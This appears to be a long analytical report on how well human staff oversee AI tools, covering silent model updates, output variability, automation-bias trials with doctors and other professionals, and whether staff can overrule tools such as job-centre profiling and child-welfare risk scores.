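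A tool's performance can hold steady even when its surroundings change a great deal. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* covers a year in which a hospital repeatedly changed its COVID-19 protocols. The hospital's model for deciding which patients need blood cultures had not been trained on data from COVID-19 patients, yet it performed as well as in its original tests. Kolla and colleagues also found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. Local knowledge of a tool therefore doesn't go out of date on a fixed schedule, so a deployer has to keep measuring the tool's performance to find out whether what its staff know is still true.

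### Changes by the provider

Providers replace old models, alter existing ones and add features. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, studied 143 changelogs from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. Leading providers released only a handful of new models in 2024 but updated them hundreds of times, according to its article *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*.

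Many of these updates improved the models, with clear gains on tests of mathematics and graduate-level knowledge. But, as with the mammography software, an update that improves a tool on average can still shift its errors to places staff don't expect. New features also change what staff need to check. After Mistral added web search to its assistant Le Chat, for example, a user who had learned to watch for invented facts would also have to judge whether the web pages behind an answer were reliable.

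Some updates come without an announcement. With ordinary software components, a customer can see the version number, test a new version and decide when to adopt it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that a language model running on the provider's computers can change without a new version number or the customer's consent. This also affects organisations that don't buy models directly, because many workplace tools depend on another company's model. Outside China, almost all of the 30 prominent AI agents in a 2025 index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. A hospital's supplier may therefore not know about a change either.

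Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tried to count such changes. For more than four months, they sent the same one-letter message every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which customers' software reaches a model. Some providers reveal the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, and a lasting shift in those probabilities suggests something has changed. The researchers found 37 probable changes on 29 of the endpoints, about 15 per cent. Two providers would not share details.

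The method also detects hardware changes and cannot show whether the answers got better or worse. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so the count is weak evidence about the closed models behind most well-known products.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a large change in one closed model. Researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart and under the same model name, and found that its balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A model name often stays the same when the model behind it changes. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 for several successive versions of its model.

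Customers can sometimes avoid this by asking for a dated version. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined the public documentation of nine providers and found that all nine offered versioned names, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently pointed to. The study would have missed anything providers tell large customers privately.

Even a dated version may not be enough, because the software around a model also affects its answers. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained for six weeks that its quality had fallen. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Anthropic traced the problem to three product changes, none of which altered the underlying model. One, on 4 March, lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, to reduce delays. Another told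 it to be less wordy. Each change affected different users at different times. At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Anthropic needed weeks to find the cause with full access to its own system, so a caseworker or doctor could hardly have found it from the output alone.

### Why language models are harder to learn

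People learn to use a conventional tool by noticing what it does and expecting the same next time. This works for a fixed risk model, because the same data always produce the same score, but a language model can give different answers to the same question even when nobody has updated it.

Most of this variation is deliberate. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time. It gives every candidate a score, z, and the software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one candidate at random:

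probability of a candidate = e^(z/T) ÷ (the sum of e^(z/T) over all candidates)

Temperature, written T, is a setting that affects how often a model chooses less likely words. Suppose a model is drafting instructions for a medicine, and at T = 1 "twice" has a probability of 80 per cent and "once" has 20 per cent. About one draft in five will then say "once". Lowering T to 0.5 cuts that to about 6 per cent, and raising it to 2 increases it to 33 per cent. The person reading the draft sees only one dose and can't tell that the model might have written another.

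Even a very low temperature leaves some variation. Chauvin and colleagues explain that providers process many customers' requests together and send successive requests to different machines, which slightly alters the scores. When two candidates have nearly equal scores, that small change can decide which one appears.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 contradicted its own earlier answers 2.8 per cent of the time and GPT-4 7.0 per cent of the time. Those models are now old, and the rate depends on the task and settings, but the problem has affected workplace tools. Scientific American reports that a team at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested an application that finds research on genetic variants and got different results when they asked it the same question several times in a short period.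 Such inconsistency makes errors harder to report, because a colleague who tries to reproduce one may get a correct answer and conclude that the first person misread the output.

A high average score can also hide scattered lapses. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts. But when the researchers calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, the same five models averaged 85.8 per cent.

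The pattern of errors matters more to an overseer than the size of the drop. When one of the 12 best models made errors in a family of four questions, they were usually all on one question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. A staff member who tested a tool on three similar questions could easily conclude that it was reliable at the task, and then encounter the fourth in a real case.

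Professionals also can't rely on their own sense of what is difficult to predict where a model will fail. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest tasks. The wording of the wrong answers didn't give much warning either. Another AI model labelled these answers and found signs of doubt or alternative suggestions in only about a fifth of them.

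These error rates do not apply directly to office work. The researchers chose questions that at least one of a small group of models had already answered wrongly, and misread images accounted for nearly three quarters of the wrong answers. The best models may have much lower error rates on ordinary text, but as the previous section showed, rarer errors are harder for a reviewer to catch.

The same study suggests how quickly knowledge of a model's weak spots can go out of date. The researchers collected the questions between May and July 2026, and by November newer models were answering nearly all of them correctly. A list of typical mistakes compiled that summer would have been largely obsolete by autumn for users of those models, and it would not have covered the remaining errors.

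### What no overseer can find out

Even a skilled overseer can't get some information, because only the provider has it. Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of the nine providers published quantitative safety results, but none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model a customer receives is the one the provider tested. A hospital that uses a model to draft letters could read a reassuring safety report without being able to check that it describes the same model.

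Customers usually cannot see the standing instructions a provider gives its model or the filters it applies to the answers. Some providers send different requests to different models or configurations, and none of the nine disclosed in its responses which one had handled a request. If two social workers get notes of very different quality from the same tool, they may be unable to tell whether the provider handled their requests differently.

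Testing can make up for part of this. A deployer that checks a sample of its own cases can measure error rates without knowing about the training data or hidden instructions. But the results apply only to the tool as it was during the test. To know when to test again, the deployer has to hear about changes from the provider or detect them itself. Chauvin and colleagues' cheap method for detecting changes works only if the provider reveals the probabilities behind its model's answers. They found these probabilities at only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models.

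Contracts can also hinder testing. Six of the nine providers had terms of service that either restricted benchmarking (systematic performance testing) or banned certain competitive uses in ways that could discourage outside evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for testing in the public interest.

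## Do training and professional experience close the gap?

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences randomly divided the doctors into two groups of 22. One group received the model's advice unaltered. For the other, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

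*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent on average for their diagnostic reasoning, while those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the loss on those cases may have been about twice as large. Haste is unlikely to explain the difference, because the doctors had 75 minutes, or more than 12 minutes a case. They were also free to ignore the model and use ordinary reference works.

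So doctors who have taken a 20-hour course can still be misled by bad advice. We don't know whether the course helped them, because every doctor in the trial had taken it. They lost 14 points, but untrained doctors might have lost 28 or the same 14. The trial also had no group working without AI, so we don't know whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, treats results from trials that lack the necessary comparison group as a reason for more research, not as established findings.

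*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, by the same team, tested whether trained doctors do better with a language model than without one. After 60 doctors took AI training, the researchers gave some of them a language model and the rest only conventional resources. The doctors with the model averaged 71.4 per cent and the others 42.6 per cent, in about the same time per case. Again everyone had the training, so the trial measures the benefit of access to the model and can't show whether the training helped.

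*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial, found that a language model gave no significant benefit to 50 American doctors, whom the researchers had not selected for AI training. They scored 76 per cent with it and 74 per cent without. The Pakistani doctors gained much more, but this may not be because of their course. The Americans had far less room to improve, since they started from 74 per cent and the Pakistanis from 42.6 per cent.

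### How much of the error comes from the tool?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias: acting on a tool's wrong advice (errors of commission) and failing to act because the tool gave no alert (errors of omission). The Pennsylvania oncologists whose mortality model stopped prompting them were at risk of errors of omission. Nearly all the experiments in this section test only for errors of commission.

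The ClinicalTrials.Veeva registration for the Pakistani trial of flawed advice lists several explanations for why people accept a tool's output: overconfidence in technology, diffusion of responsibility (each person assumes someone else is checking) and cognitive offloading (people rely on the tool instead of thinking the problem through).

However, a doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) took account of this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the rest, it ran without showing the doctor anything.

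When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8 per cent of consultations where the doctor could see its suggestions, and in 38.8 per cent where the doctor could not. A case that misleads a model often misleads a doctor too. Only the 17-point difference could be due to automation bias, and with so few doctors it was not statistically significant. An experiment without this kind of baseline can make automation bias look much larger than it is.

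A trial with real patients also offers some reassurance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors whose patients had first used a chatbot with notes by doctors whose patients had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which is evidence against the doctors having copied the AI's assessments. But nobody had planted errors, so the trial does not measure how many mistakes the doctors would have caught.

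### What experience protects against

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with the help of suggestions, some of them wrong. Sánchez traces the results by level of experience:

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

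When the AI's suggestions were correct, beginners and very experienced radiologists were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy with a good tool might see no difference between them. The very experienced radiologists did better when the suggestion was wrong, but they still gave the wrong rating in more than half of those cases.

The last column overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it compares them with correct suggestions instead of unaided reading, so part of the difference comes from the help the correct suggestions gave. The groups were also small, and radiologists may take more care with real patients.

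A simulation with 20 radiology residents supports the same conclusion. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, more senior residents were much less susceptible to automation bias, with an odds ratio of 0.09. If the AI's estimates misled junior residents in half their cases, that ratio would mean they misled senior residents in about 8 per cent. An effect that large from 20 people is probably an overestimate, and the residents read written descriptions of the images, not the images themselves.

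Experience probably helps because veterans can form a firm judgment of their own and compare it with the AI tool's output. In terms of signal detection theory, they are more sensitive to errors in their own field. This would not help them catch errors that only local knowledge reveals, such as the outdated kidney test in the discharge letter.

The skills that staff gain through experience may also decline as they use AI. Sánchez cites a study of doctors performing colonoscopies, whose detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent in examinations without AI after they began using it routinely. The researchers compared the periods before and after with no control group, so something other than AI use may explain the fall. If the effect is real, though, routine use weakens the skill that senior staff need for oversight.

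### Recruiters, lenders and cadets

The largest experiment with professionals outside medicine comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to "hire" or "lend to" from 12 pairs of these people. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their choices had performed.

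About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received them from a "generic" system that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told this group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed each applicant's grade for gender and nationality.

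The warning made no detectable difference. The professionals followed the generic, discriminatory system as much as the fair one. Those who worked alone favoured women, those with the fair system favoured neither sex, and those with the generic system favoured men. The generic system also shifted choices against Italians.

When the system rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals still chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by following either system throughout. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias. Yet the generic system's small influence was still enough to reverse the direction of the gender discrimination.

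The stakes were only a few euros, and real recruiters know more than six things about an applicant. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override. They also said they got no feedback on whether they or the system had been right. A person could spend years choosing applicants under those conditions without getting any better at judging the tool's advice.

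*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examined whether general knowledge of AI makes people more or less reliant on it. About 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers scored each person's AI background from quiz questions, practical experience and how much they had heard or read about AI.

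People with the least AI background changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. The rise was steepest for familiarity alone, from 19 to 29 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

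If they are right, a one-hour awareness session could leave staff more trusting than before. But nobody in the experiment took a course, and people who know about AI differ from others in many ways. Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often correct. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so there is little data for the top of the scale.

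Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, where all students learn about AI, and to 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI's advice was wrong and the person could have checked it, the cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of switching to the wrong answer, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the AI as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, whereas the description made almost no difference to how often the public changed theirs.

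The cadets' training may be the reason, but the comparison is a weak test of it. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77 per cent correct in the practice rounds against 52 per cent. The statistical model included both practice scores and AI background, and neither predicted who would follow wrong advice. Knowledge of AI, at least as the questionnaire measured it, does not seem to be what protected the cadets.

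Kahn and colleagues add that the cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in roughly 45 per cent of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because it appears to include people who already agreed with the advice and so had nothing to change.

### Explanations and citations

An explanation of an AI tool's answer should help a reviewer find errors, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two studies in which this was a problem. Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. Practice with a tool may not help either. In an experiment that its researchers described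 in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of using it.

However, the format of the explanation may matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan.

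| Advice from GPT-4 | Cases in which GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| A ranked list of five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% (first on the list) |
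| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The last column offers little support for this, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. Part of the improvement may come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in one more case when it reasoned step by step than when it gave only a diagnosis.

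The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of GPT-4's correctness. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. But that analysis discarded the cases where the format could have mattered most. Step-by-step reasoning still did better in another analysis, which kept all the cases and adjusted for GPT-4's correctness. GPT-4 made only four to seven wrong diagnoses in each format, too few to settle the question.

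More worryingly, doctors followed a wrong diagnosis far more often when it came first in a ranked list than when it was shown on its own. Doctors learn to think in lists of possible diagnoses, so the format should have encouraged them to consider alternatives, but they may have assumed from the familiar layout that someone had already weighed them.

Citations have a similar weakness. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that answers dermatology questions and links to its sources. Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions on their own. They then saw the assistant's answers, judged whether each source supported them, and could change their own answers. Average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 of their wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

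The dangerous cases are those in which the doctor was right and the assistant was wrong. In these cases, doctors kept their correct answer 23 out of 25 times when they thought none of the sources supported the assistant, but only 8 out of 23 times when they thought at least one did. An AI literacy course would probably teach doctors to check the sources, as these doctors did, but checking often led them to the wrong answer.

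The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing sources at random, so doctors already inclined to change their minds may have been more likely to see support in a source. Even so, the study suggests that telling staff to "check the citations" is not enough. They also have to ask whether the source applies to the patient and whether other evidence supports a different conclusion.

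### Warning signals

General warnings and explanations do little to help a reviewer decide which outputs need the most attention. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. A nudge changes how people see a choice but leaves them free to decide. Seventy-two AI-trained doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the advice contained planted errors, as in the team's earlier trial.

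The doctors in the nudge group saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests at the top of the panel, and a rating and a coloured light beside each piece of advice. According to the trial registration from Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models from different companies each produce a confidence score for the advice, and the software averages the scores. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100 per cent, and green only at 100 per cent. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90 per cent, an average confidence of 82 per cent would give a red light and 95 per cent an orange one.

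The nudge group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the advice, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. That is about half of the 14 points that doctors lost because of flawed advice in the earlier trial. The comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT, and the true benefit of the nudge could be anywhere from very small to nearly as large as that loss. The doctors saw the accuracy figure and the lights together, so the trial does not show which helped.

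A signal like this lets busy reviewers be suspicious of only a few outputs, which they need when errors are rare. But the researchers wrote the errors themselves, and other models may detect deliberate errors more easily than mistakes they would have made too. If all three models would make the same mistake, the light could turn green beside a wrong answer.

### What kind of training helps, and by how much?

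None of these experiments randomly assigned professionals to take a course or not and then compared how many of a tool's errors each group caught, so they don't show how much training helps. The closest figure is the 7.6-point gain from the nudge, but the nudge was added to training, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of training itself.

They do give some idea of what a useful course would contain. General facts about AI look least promising, because AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice in the West Point comparison. Knowledge of the work itself looks more valuable, so it makes sense to give the riskiest checks to experienced staff and let them keep practising without the tool. The cadets' response to the testing descriptions suggests that people can also use a tool's record if someone tells them what it is. A course should therefore include local knowledge of the staff's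 own tool, with a refresher after each update.

Practice on realistic errors, with immediate feedback, would supply what the recruiters and lenders said they lacked. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a similar pilot in which medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through an exercise with a chatbot. The practice cases should include long runs of correct outputs. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies. Staff who train on outputs that are wrong half the time may not stay as suspicious at work.

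An organisation that deploys AI tools can run the missing experiment itself. Organisations are expected to support AI literacy under European law, but they can't tell from an attendance list whether staff catch more errors after training. The organisation could train a randomly chosen half of a team, then give everyone the same practice cases with planted errors before training the other half. Suppose untrained staff catch a third of the errors, as the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation did, and the organisation hopes training will raise this to a half. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement, each group would need to review about 135 planted errors in total, or 34 people with four errors each. The real number would be somewhat higher, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

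The organisation should also count each group's false alarms, to find out whether the course has improved people's sensitivity or only lowered their criterion.

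## Can staff overrule the tool or have it switched off?

A caseworker who recognises a wrong output still needs the authority to act on it. That could mean overruling that output, suspending the tool, or refusing to buy it or renew the contract. Different people usually hold these powers, and the staff who see errors most often have the least authority to act on them.

| Power | What it can correct | Who usually holds it |
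|---|---|---|
| Overrule one output | A wrong score, draft or recommendation in a single case | The professional handling the case, sometimes only with a supervisor's agreement |
| Suspend the tool | An error that recurs in many cases | A senior manager, such as a hospital's clinical lead |
| Refuse purchase or renewal | A tool that doesn't suit the work | Executives and procurement staff or, in government, a ministry |

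A recruiter who notices that the screening software drops everyone with a career gap can reinstate the applicants whose files come up, but colleagues who haven't noticed will go on rejecting the others. Only someone who can suspend the software or change its settings can stop the error, and the recruiter may not know whom to tell unless the employer has given that job to a named officer or committee.

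### Power on paper

Advisers in the Polish job centres could overrule the profiling algorithm but almost never did. It sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Staff entered each person's details and their answers to a computer-based interview, and each entry earned 0 to 8 points, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. The questions sounded open, but HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, notes that the one about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 fixed answers. The algorithm put 2 per cent of people in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III, where people had a poor chance of getting help.

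The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that advisers changed 0.58 per cent of profiles. They seem to have changed so few partly because they were short of time, feared trouble with superiors and believed the computer was objective. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that research on oversight has concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the setting. It identifies four kinds of factors that affected what advisers did: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

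Staff agreed with the computer 99 times out of 100, but general satisfaction with the tool is unlikely to be the reason. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. These are the views of job centres rather than of individual advisers.

The job centres couldn't switch the system off either, because a national statute and a ministerial regulation had introduced profiling. A centre that thought it useless could only complain. The scheme ended only after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on data protection grounds and a later government withdrew it.

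In the UK, the dispute is about the software's design. The Home Office, the interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases officials should consider next and what action to consider. Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year obtaining documents about it through freedom of information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials had to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and they had longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. The group asked what would stop officials facing targets and backlogs from rubber-stamping the recommendations.

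The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant. It said that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It also said that accepting a recommendation does not by itself trigger the action, because staff must still enter it in a separate casework system. According to the Home Office, IPIC only prioritises cases and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail, and the department checks a random sample of the data and rules every year.

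The Commissioner accepted this account in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), but the case was about whether the Home Office had to release more documents, not how carefully officials review recommendations. The lack of targets counts in the Home Office's favour, as does the separate entry step, which gives officials a second chance to stop. Neither contradicts Privacy International's point that rejecting takes more work than accepting. The group has since filed a complaint with the ICO about IPIC and another tool, Computer Weekly reports. In October 2026, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) still listed IPIC among the systems that the Home Office was trialling or using.

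### Why agreeing is safer

It is sensible to ask staff why they overrode the tool, because this discourages careless overrides and gives the organisation a record of where the tool may be going wrong. But it is a problem to ask for a reason only when staff override the tool and not when they accept its output. A simple calculation shows how much difference this can make.

Suppose an official thinks there is a probability q that a recommendation is wrong. Overruling it costs c in paperwork, plus blame of b₁ if the override turns out to be a mistake. Agreeing costs no paperwork, but brings blame of b₂ if the recommendation turns out to be wrong. For the official personally, overruling is the better choice only if

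q > (c + b₁)/(b₁ + b₂)

If there is no paperwork and both mistakes bring equal blame, the official should overrule the tool whenever it is more likely wrong than right. If the paperwork is half as unpleasant as the blame (c = 0.5, b₁ = b₂ = 1), the official has to be more than 75 per cent sure that the tool is wrong. If agreeing with a wrong recommendation also brings only half as much blame, because "the system recommended it", the threshold reaches 100 per cent and the official never gains by overruling.

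These numbers are assumptions, and the formula leaves out conscience and any concern for the person whose case it is. Many professionals overrule tools despite the paperwork and the risk of blame. But the calculation explains how an organisation can give its staff full authority, as the law sometimes requires, and still get almost no overrides. In signal detection terms, the paperwork and the blame raise the criterion, which is how strong the evidence of an error must be before staff act on it, and better training in spotting errors would not lower it.

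In child protection, fear of blame gives staff more reason to follow a high risk score than a low one, because the mistake that ends careers is usually leaving a child in danger. Staff feel pressure to act on a high score, but a low score offers them little protection if they do nothing and a child is hurt. In Douglas County, Colorado, some caseworkers who had decided against an investigation worried that a supervisor would reverse the decision "because of the score".

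Most cases in which staff wrongly agree with a tool never come to light, but after a serious harm, investigators look for the person who signed. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew suddenly had to fly the aircraft with confusing instrument readings. Much of the later discussion centred on the pilots' errors.

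Elish used case histories, which show how such blame arises but not how often. The pilots also made errors, and a person with limited control may still deserve some of the blame. The idea fits office work best where an employer counts a signature as oversight but gives the signer no real chance to withhold it. Cigna's doctors, who signed denials in batches, would be an example if the reporting is right, although they had more status and protection than most caseworkers.

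### Staff who went their own way

Incentives do not always make staff follow risk scores they disagree with, and in Douglas County staff mostly did not follow them. Small teams of caseworkers there read each report of suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether it needs an investigation. The county's human services department developed a risk score with researchers at the Auckland University of Technology and tested it by randomly assigning teams to see the score or work without it. The department also agreed to film the meetings. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings, which covered 207 reports.

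The software used 460 pieces of information from past records to predict whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years, and gave a score from 1 to 20. Children who scored below 9 had a less than 5 per cent chance of removal, and those who scored 20 had a 35 per cent chance. Teams read the family's history and the new report and discussed them before they opened the score. This order probably helped them stay independent, since they had already formed a view when they saw the score. The whole process took about 12 minutes a report on average.

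Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered whether it could rule out that someone had caused the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a team to contact colleagues already looking into the same family. Both changes were towards doing more. The larger trial found a similar pattern. Teams with scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to close low-risk ones.

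Scores in the middle of the range frustrated the caseworkers, who had to choose between investigating and closing the report. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and another called such scores "useless". When a score surprised them, they usually looked for a flaw in the tool. One caseworker said, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think." One team closed a report with a score of 19, reasoning that the software had missed that the child had food and soap and had eventually got home from school.

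Across the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the score and the decision to investigate. But the estimate is imprecise, and the odds of an investigation could be about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1, or several times lower. The transcripts are better evidence here than the statistics, but they come from one county, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

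The teams clearly had the power to overrule the score and used it, but it is much less certain that they used it well. Several team members assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but the tool did not use criminal records. All had attended a mandatory three-hour training session, yet some admitted that they had not read the training materials or did not understand what the scores meant. Eiermann and colleagues also did not see anyone question a score that matched the team's own view, so a wrong score that agreed with a wrong judgment would have gone unchallenged.

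Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a similar 20-point score since 2016 but gives staff less freedom when scores are high. A call screener takes the report, runs the tool and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides. If the score is 18 or higher, the supervisor must go through a separate override process to close the case without an investigation. The screener, who spoke to the caller and may know best why the score is wrong, therefore cannot overrule it alone.

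For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors there. They said they overrode scores mainly because of the details of the allegation and the family's situation. In one case, the score seemed high because the tool had counted a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, separated parents had repeatedly reported each other, and each report could raise the score. Workers also overruled low scores for such reasons. They investigated one low-scoring case because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative, about whom the tool had no information.

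These are good reasons, and they depend on facts the tool did not have. But the staff knew very little about the tool itself, partly because the county had deliberately told them little about how it worked, fearing they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. They taught themselves by betting on what a score would be, or by running the same referral with and without a family member to see what changed. They often predicted scores accurately, but still saw some they could not explain. Kawakami and colleagues also found that organisational pressures affected how much staff relied on the score, whatever they thought of the technology.

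Disregarding a good score can lead to worse decisions. According to *Better Together?* (2025), which describes another randomised trial of such a tool, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated, so human screening without a score evidently misses many cases. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, followed 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months in a randomised evaluation. When supervisors could see the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, while little changed for the others. There were also fewer new reports of maltreatment.

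Part of that fall may have occurred because children in foster care are less exposed to new harm at home. Placement also causes harms that a count of reports would miss. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat Douglas County's independence as a success in itself. A team that ignores every score avoids automation bias but also gets no benefit from the tool.

### What an override rate can show

An organisation that wants to know whether its staff can overrule an AI tool in practice will probably start by counting how often they do. A rate near zero, as in Poland, is a reason to investigate, but like the approval rate for Claude Code, it proves nothing by itself. A high rate could mean that staff are alert, that the tool is poor, or that nobody trusts it.

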